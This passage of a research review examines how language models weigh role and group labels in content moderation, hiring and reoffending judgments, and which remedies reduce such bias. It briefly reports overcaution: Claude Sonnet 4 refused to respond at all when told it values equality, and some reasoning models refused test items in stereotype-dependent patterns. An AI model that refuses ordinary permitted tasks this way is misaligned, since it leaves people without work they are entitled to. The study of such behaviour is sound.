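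About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a system that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation did better, and only after the prompt defined reclaimed and derogatory use. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use, but its developers designed it to screen chatbot requests, not social media posts.

The comparison with people was unfair in one respect, because the annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group, but the basic prompt didn't tell the models to assume this. The prompt with definitions did, so some of the improvement may have come from information about the speaker rather than the definitions. Llama 3 became less accurate even with that prompt. ShieldGemma, which received a simpler note that reclaimed language was allowed, gave lower scores to both reclaimed and derogatory posts, so it would also let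 more real abuse through.

### Telling a model what to look for

An obvious remedy is to instruct the model to judge what the writer is doing. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested whether models follow such instructions. They gave four models the same texts under three rules: flag offensive wording, flag harmful intent, or flag usable instructions for doing harm.

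Under the wording rule, the models often flagged mild, joking or quoted language that the rule allowed. Under the intent rule, GPT-5.2 missed 67% of the harmful texts in a collection of public comments, but only 10% of those in a collection from OpenAI. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 75% of the harmful texts in the first collection and 20% in the second.

The models also confused the rules. A question about how to kill someone and get away with it shows harmful intent but provides no instructions, yet Llama 3.1 70B flagged it under both rules. When the two rules required different answers, GPT-5.2 got both right in 17–53% of cases and Llama in 6–38%, depending on the collection.

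The answer key came from a formula applied to GPT-4.1's ratings of each text, so some of the models' apparent errors may be errors in the key. Five people checked 200 of the texts, and their majority judgment about intent matched the key 84% of the time. They agreed with one another only 71% of the time, which suggests that intent is often unclear from the text alone. The study didn't vary group names, but it gives some reason to doubt that the instruction "ignore the group and judge the intent" would work.

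### Missing context and unequal costs

Some of these errors are defensible because moderators often see a post without knowing who wrote it, what was said before it or which forum it came from. "I am a recovering addict and I need advice" is almost certainly sincere on a recovery forum, but it could be mockery in a reply to someone who has just relapsed.

The two kinds of error also do different harm. Removing the post silences someone who needs help, while leaving up an attack may drive its targets off the site. If 50 of every 1,000 posts were harmful and the models made errors at the average rates Hu found across the seven collections, OLMo would flag 93 harmless posts and miss 27 harmful ones, while Qwen2.5 32B would flag 177 and miss 4. OLMo is the better choice if the two errors are equally bad, but Qwen is better if a miss is more than about 3.7 times as bad as a false alarm.

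A site can also send posts the model is unsure about to a person. When Hu set aside the half of the items on which Qwen2.5 32B was least confident, the model's error rate fell from 14% on all items to 4% on the rest. OLMo's fell only from 32% to 25%, because it was often confident when it was wrong.

Flagging a comment for human review because it names a group may do less harm than deleting it automatically. Dixon and colleagues point out that if a site reviews every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, comments containing "gay" might even appear sooner than others. But Hartmann and colleagues warn that reviewers can trust a score too much and approve a mistaken flag.

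## Where the weighting comes from and what changes it

The classifier that gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score had learned from comments that used "gay" disproportionately in insults. When a large language model rates an ex-convict lower, there are more possible causes. The model may have learned an association from its pretraining text, post-training may have changed how much that association affects its answers, or the model may be generalizing from earlier cases in the same conversation. A remedy for one of these causes may not affect the others.

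### Associations learned from text

A model trained on millions of sentences about felons and nurses can list what writers tend to say about them. Nicolas and Caliskan sorted the characteristics that models gave for 87 social categories into 14 themes, including morality, deviance, ability, health and status. One noun can therefore affect several judgments. "Addict" might lower a rating of honesty through its association with deviance, and a rating of employability through its association with poor health. All four models produced much the same themes, though some mentioned particular themes more often. The associations also predicted what the models wrote in an unrelated task, telling stories about people in these categories.

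This shows that models have such associations, but not where they got them. Changing the training text tests that more directly. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) reports that models given extra training on tweets by American partisans took on the biases in those tweets. So training text can create a bias, although concentrated training on partisan tweets is a much stronger intervention than scattering the same tweets through an ordinary training set.

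An association doesn't always affect a judgment. In the Ukrainian tests, the models that most preferred stereotypical sentences about displaced people did not blame them more often when forced to name a culprit. But *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models and found that stronger associations predicted discriminatory choices in medical decisions. The two studies used different groups, languages and kinds of decision, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

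### Reading and changing a model's activations

A language model converts a description into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces an answer. A linear probe is a simple formula for estimating one fact from these numbers. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results with a constant. A total above zero is classified as "warm", for example. Researchers find the weights by training the probe on examples whose answers they already know.

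Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Artificial Impressions*, trained probes to detect warmth and competence, two main dimensions of people's impressions of others. They had three small open models each write about 275,000 messages from imaginary users with particular traits, such as "friendly and meticulous". They then fed each model its own messages and trained probes to recover the traits from its activations. The best probes were right about 80–90% of the time for warmth and 75–85% for competence.

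Asking the models directly worked much less well. When a model described its impression of the user it was talking to, it matched the original trait only 48–57% of the time, close to chance, because it nearly always answered favourably. It did better (60–81%) when asked about the writer of a text as a third person. A model's stated opinion of someone may therefore be less informative than its activations.

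But a probe shows only that the information is present in the model, not that the model uses it. The probes' readings did predict the quality of the models' replies and how much the replies hedged. This suggests that the models use the information, but a confused message might get a worse reply simply because it is hard to understand.

Researchers can test whether a model uses the information by changing its activations with a steering vector. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) made a steering vector for competence. They took a model's average activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted its average activations for sentences a novice might write.

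Suppose a model had only two activations, averaging (3, 1) for experts and (1, 1) for novices. The steering vector would be the difference, (2, 0), which points along the first activation. Someone whose description produced (2.5, 4) would score 2.5 in that direction, closer to the experts' 3 than to the novices' 1. Adding half the vector would change the activations to (3.5, 4). If the model relies on this direction, it should then treat the person as more competent.

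Fuentes and Mueller tried this on three models deciding whether to hire candidates for an IT job. The table shows the share of candidates the models would hire.

| Model | Vector subtracted | No change | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 53% | 78% | 78% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41% | 95% | 99% |

So something like perceived competence can affect these models' hiring decisions. Llama's ordinary decisions, however, seemed to depend on other attributes.

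The researchers also changed how users described themselves when asking work-related questions. Stating a relevant occupation raised the competence score in nearly every field, which is a reasonable use of a role label. Demographic descriptions also shifted the score, sometimes without changing the reading level of the model's reply. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that tests of behaviour underestimate bias. The evidence on race and gender is mixed, since the text describes racial differences but, according to a caption, differences by race and gender were not significant. Income had a clearer effect, which also appeared in the replies.

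A difference in activations does harm only if it affects an answer. A difference that doesn't affect one decision could still affect another, and the steering results make this plausible. But they don't show that the natural differences are large enough to matter, because steering may change the activations much more than a different demographic label would.

### What post-training changes

Researchers isolate the effect of post-training by comparing a model with its base model, the version that has only learned to predict text. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compares ten such pairs. It uses made-up candidates for 177 occupations, with stated demographics and measurable qualifications, to estimate how much each affected a model's decisions.

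| Effect on hiring | Size after post-training, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Advantage for women | 5.0 times |
| Advantage for Black candidates | 5.1 times |
| Penalty for disabled candidates | 2.5 times |
| Weight on qualifications | 3.4 to 4.5 times |

Post-training increased all the demographic effects, but it also increased the effect of qualifications. Sex and race gained some weight relative to qualifications, while disability lost some, even though the penalty for disability more than doubled. Post-training can therefore make a label more harmful but less likely to outweigh a candidate's qualifications.

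Across 20 post-trained models, women were 13% more likely to be selected than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates were 8% more likely than white ones. Disabled candidates were 6% less likely than candidates without a disability. In earlier field experiments, human employers gave 32% fewer positive responses to Black applicants and 41% fewer to disabled ones.

Post-training may not have created all of these effects. The base models hardly responded to qualifications, and a model that chooses almost at random will show small label effects whatever associations it has learned. Post-training may have made the models good enough at the task to reveal associations they already had. This explanation is less convincing for the advantage given to Black candidates, which is the opposite of what human employers did, so some of that advantage probably comes from post-training.

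Post-trained models also gave women, Black people and disabled people more credit than other candidates for the same general skills, which resembles an interpretive effect. Disabled candidates gained the least of the three groups.

Wang and colleagues looked for a reason in the safety examples used to train Olmo 3, a model with public training data. Examples defending the equal standing of disabled people were 34% less common than similar examples about gender and 40% less common than those about race. This scarcity is a plausible explanation, but the comparison covers only three groups in one family of models. If the explanation is right, models could treat people labeled "felon" or "addict" even worse, because safety examples that defend felons are presumably rare.

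*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared another ten pairs on jobs that usually require a degree. Post-training made models better at choosing applicants whose skills and experience fitted the job. It also made them 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants, whose age was apparent only from their graduation date. The share of applicants whom every model rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Much of this probably reflects agreement about qualifications, but the rate varied from 12.2% to 21.7% between demographic groups, mainly because of age.

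In Olmo, the bias against older applicants came from supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The same stage produced the largest improvement in choosing qualified applicants, so a developer couldn't just skip it. Bone and colleagues cite Itzhak and colleagues, who found that the original training text matters most for a model's biases and that later training has a secondary effect. Both findings can be true if the original text supplies most of a model's associations and post-training changes how strongly they affect its decisions.

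### Extra reasoning for unexpected pairings

A model may need more reasoning when a person's label and conduct are an unexpected combination, such as an ex-convict who returns a wallet. Lee and Lai (2025) measured something similar in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* by adapting the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to time people's responses. Instead of time, they counted the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the intermediate steps that reasoning models write before they answer.

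In one of ten tests, a model received an instruction always to categorise men under "career" and women under "family", or the reverse, and then had to say where "Steve" belonged. The instruction determined the answer in both versions, so any difference in token use reflects how much reasoning the model used to follow it. OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more tokens on average when the pairings contradicted common associations. DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 8B mostly showed the same pattern.

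Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the opposite in the tests of race and gender, using more tokens on the stereotypical pairings. The term "IAT" appeared 1,672 times in its reasoning, so it often recognised the test. Recognising the test doesn't fully explain the reversal, because the term appeared more often when the pairings went against the stereotype.

All five models also used extra tokens when they had to put flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones, so the extra tokens aren't necessarily a sign of prejudice. The test closest to a role label, on whether mental and physical illnesses are temporary or permanent, gave no consistent result across models.

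Some models also refused to answer, so the stereotype could affect the outcome as well as the amount of reasoning. Of o3-mini's 761 refusals, 85% were for pairings that went against the stereotype, while 84% of Claude's 2,756 were for pairings that matched it. Lee and Lai suggest repeating the test with a strict token limit. If a model needs more steps to process a description of an honest ex-convict than a dishonest one, a limit might make its judgment of the honest one worse.

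Evidence that more reasoning makes a model fairer is mixed. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning reduced bias on association tests by up to 91% in some settings, but the effect varied with the model and the subject. Jia and colleagues found no significant reduction. Longer reasoning lessened the effect of loaded patient notes but didn't remove it.

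### Stereotypes that form during a task

A model can also develop a bias about a group it has never encountered. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, had models play a hiring game that psychologists had designed for people. In each of 40 rounds, the model hired one of four applicants for a job, each from a different invented group (Tufa, Aima, Reku or Weki). It was then told whether the hire had succeeded. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job, but the model wasn't told this.

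The 20 jobs fell into four types, based on whether people see them as requiring warmth and competence. Doctors, for example, score high on both and janitors low on both. To measure how far a model sorted the groups into different types of job, the researchers used a stratification index:

index = 2 − average entropy of the groups' jobs

Entropy measures how evenly a group's members are spread across the four types. It is the sum of −p × log₂ p over the types, where p is the share of the group's hires in each type. Entropy is 0 if all the Tufas work in one type of job, 1 if they are split equally between two, and 2 if they are split equally across all four. The index therefore runs from 0 (no sorting) to 2 (each group confined to one type).

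| Who chose | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, with written reasoning | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without written reasoning | 1.79 |
| o3 | 1.83 |

Random choice scores above zero because each group gets only about ten jobs, which rarely spread out evenly by chance.

The models sorted the groups much more strongly than people did. The invented names don't explain this, because the sorting differed from one game to the next, and models showed little preference when given only one vacancy. Newer and larger models tended to sort more. When neither model wrote out its reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model.

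Wu and colleagues' explanation is that the models explored too little. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths had proposed the same explanation for people in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* (2022). Suppose a model hires a Tufa as a doctor and the hire succeeds. For the next medical job, it picks another Tufa, who probably succeeds too. By the end it has plenty of evidence that Tufas make good doctors and none about Wekis, who would have done equally well.

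The models may not have made a mistake. Everyone had a 90% success rate, so any way of choosing would average 36 successes in 40 rounds. Sticking with Tufas therefore didn't lower the models' expected number of successes, though it could do the Wekis a great deal of harm.

The same habit also stopped models from learning about real differences. In another version, each group was best at one type of job, with success rates from 75% to 90%. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the best group for a job only 26% of the time, when guessing would give 25%, and playing 80 rounds didn't help. When the researchers lowered everyone's chance of success to 10%, the models tried more alternatives and sorted the groups less, as the explanation predicts.

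In this game, the models used one Tufa's conduct to predict the next one's. A rental assistant that remembers past cases could likewise expect damage from the next "ex-convict" after one man with a conviction damages a flat, even if every stereotype had been removed from its training text.

### Deleting the label or replacing the noun

The earlier theft example shows how these two remedies differ. The table gives the reader's estimate of the chance that Daniel keeps lost wallets for two versions of the file, one that states both his conviction and the label and one that contains only the label.

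| What happens to "criminal" | File also states the conviction | File contains only the label |
|---|---|---|
| Left in | 64% | 40% |
| Deleted | 40% | 20% |
| Replaced with "convicted of theft in 2015" | 40% | 40% |

The correct estimate is 40% in both columns. Deleting the noun prevents double counting in the first column but removes the only sign of a conviction in the second. Replacing the noun with the fact works in both, if someone knows the fact.

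Deleting a label is easy, but it doesn't always remove the label's effect, because other details can reveal the same information. Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, cite a 2019 study of classifiers that predicted people's occupations from online biographies. The classifiers still showed gender bias after the researchers removed names and pronouns. Similarly, models inferred diagnoses that the mental health vignettes never mentioned. But in the hiring game, deleting the group names would remove the effect completely, because the applicants differed only in those names.

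Most of the evidence for replacing the noun comes from studies of people, such as the comparison of "violent criminals" with "people who have committed a violent crime". Nobody seems to have run that comparison on a language model. Having models rewrite loaded patient notes helped only a little. A replacement can also be too vague. "Person with a conviction", for example, leaves out the offence and the date.

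### Adding facts about the person

Describing a person's conduct leaves the role label in place but gives the model better information to use. Wang and colleagues' hiring experiment provides some evidence for this. When a profile left out work experience, post-trained models penalised women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more than other people with the same gap. Post-training reduced these groups' relative chances of being hired by about 5–7%. Including work experience should remove that penalty.

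Wu and colleagues tested the effect of extra information in another version of their game, in which models placed refugees from four small ethnic groups in Canadian cities. When the models had only the ethnic labels, their average stratification index was 1.13. The table shows how much the index fell when the researchers added other details.

| Added details | Average fall in the index |
|---|---|
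| Age | 0.43 |
| Education | 0.59 |
| Age and education | 0.70 |
| Hair colour | 0.25 |
| Tattoo shape | 0.44 |
| Hair colour and tattoo shape | 0.42 |

This is encouraging, but it doesn't quite show that the models switched from labels to relevant facts. The researchers assigned ages and education levels at random, so they predicted who would settle well no better than ethnicity did. The models may have started sorting people by education instead, which an index of ethnic sorting wouldn't detect. Adding tattoo shape also reduced ethnic sorting about as much as adding age did, although it has no obvious connection to who would thrive in Halifax. This resembles the dilution effect in people.

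The effect also varied between models. Gemini and Claude still had an index of about 0.7 after the researchers added details. In Fuentes and Mueller's study, stating a user's relevant occupation usually narrowed the demographic gaps in two models' competence scores but often widened them in Gemma 2 9B.

Adding facts is the approach least likely to discard real information, although irrelevant details might weaken the effect of a label that deserves some weight. The main drawback is that someone has to collect and check the facts, and applicants have to reveal more about themselves. None of the details in the refugee experiment described conduct, so a better test would add an act that predicted success.

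### Telling the model to be fair

Instructions are easy to add, but the three that Wu and colleagues tried each reduced the sorting only some of the time. They told models to "try to be fair", described them as assistants that value equality, or said that the city valued diversity. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to respond at all when it was described as valuing equality.

Hall and colleagues found that telling a model to avoid biased reasoning made its decisions fairer in some tests but substantially less accurate. One possible reason is that "fair" doesn't specify what to ignore. An employer may want a model to ignore the word "criminal", give little weight to a theft in 2015 and take a fraud last year seriously. A model told only to be fair could ignore all three. A more specific instruction might avoid this, but the employer would first need to decide how much each fact should count.

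### Rewarding exploration

The most effective remedy in the hiring game was a bonus for variety. For each hire, the model earned an extra

1 / (1 + number of people from the same group already hired for that type of job)

The first Tufa hired for a type of job earned a bonus of 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3. With this bonus, almost every model sorted the groups less than random choice would, though Gemini still sorted them more. Models seem to respond better to a measurable goal than to a general appeal to fairness.

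The bonus can also override real differences in success rates between groups. Suppose Tufas succeed in 90% of medical jobs and Wekis in 75%, and the model has already hired two Tufas and no Wekis. Another Tufa is worth 0.90 + 1/3 = 1.23 points and a Weki is worth 0.75 + 1 = 1.75, so the model should hire the Weki even if its estimates of both success rates are accurate. Wu and colleagues confirmed that the bonus reduced the number of successful hires when some groups really were better suited to particular jobs.

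A bonus for uncertainty would partly avoid this drawback, because it would shrink as the model learned about a group. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) tests a hiring algorithm of this kind, though not a language model. The algorithm favours applicants whose quality is harder to predict, which can give more opportunities to under-represented groups even if it isn't designed to increase diversity. Exploration can still lower the quality of hires.

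Both kinds of bonus also need feedback. An employer eventually learns whether a new worker is any good, but a model that judges a stranger's character once may never get feedback on that judgment, so exploration doesn't help much in such cases.

### Scoring the reasoning

Hall and colleagues trained a small model, called a fairness reward model, to recognise biased reasoning in larger ones. They generated 255,000 reasoning steps from questions about social stereotypes, had GPT-4o mini label each step as biased or unbiased, and trained the small model to predict these labels.

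To make a decision, a language model reasons through the same case 32 times. The reward model scores every step from 0 to 1, with higher scores for fairer reasoning, and averages the scores for each attempt. An attempt with average score r then gets a vote proportional to

e^(r / τ)

where τ controls how strongly fairness affects the result. In one example, two attempts assessed a young Black defendant with no earlier charges. One treated his race as irrelevant, concluded that he was low risk and scored 0.931. The other cited his race, concluded that he was high risk and scored 0.699. With τ set at 0.2, the first attempt's vote counts e^(0.232 / 0.2) ≈ 3.2 times as much as the second's. If 20 attempts resembled the second and only 12 resembled the first, the fairer reasoning would still win, by about 38 votes to 20.

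The method reduced the racial gap in false predictions of reoffending by 25–75% without making the predictions less accurate. It also reduced gaps between religious groups and between sexual orientations in content moderation, and between genders in predicting occupations. But when Hall and colleagues used a Mistral model to predict reoffending, the method produced a wider racial gap in correctly identifying people who did reoffend than an ordinary majority vote did.

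Running a model 32 times takes more compute than running it once, but deciding what counts as bias is harder. GPT-4o mini's labels matched those of human annotators on 75% of a sample of steps, while the annotators agreed with one another on 88%. The model sometimes labelled a step as biased just because the step mentioned a group, even if it only repeated a fact from the file. Some content moderation models make the same mistake.

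The averaging also doesn't account for whether a biased step affected the decision. In one attempt at another case, the model said that Black defendants reoffend more often but rated the man low risk, mainly because he had only one earlier charge. In a second attempt, it relied more heavily on his race and rated him high risk. The attempts scored 0.744 and 0.745, so their votes counted almost equally.

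Hall and colleagues didn't train their reward model to detect misuse of role labels. In their examples, steps that cited a defendant's earlier charges, or the lack of them, mostly scored well, so the model seems to treat a criminal record as legitimate evidence. A version for role labels would have to penalise "he is a criminal, so he will steal" but not "he was convicted of theft last year". If it penalised every mention of "refugee", it would reduce the weight of reasoning that correctly notes that officials have already accepted a man's account of persecution.
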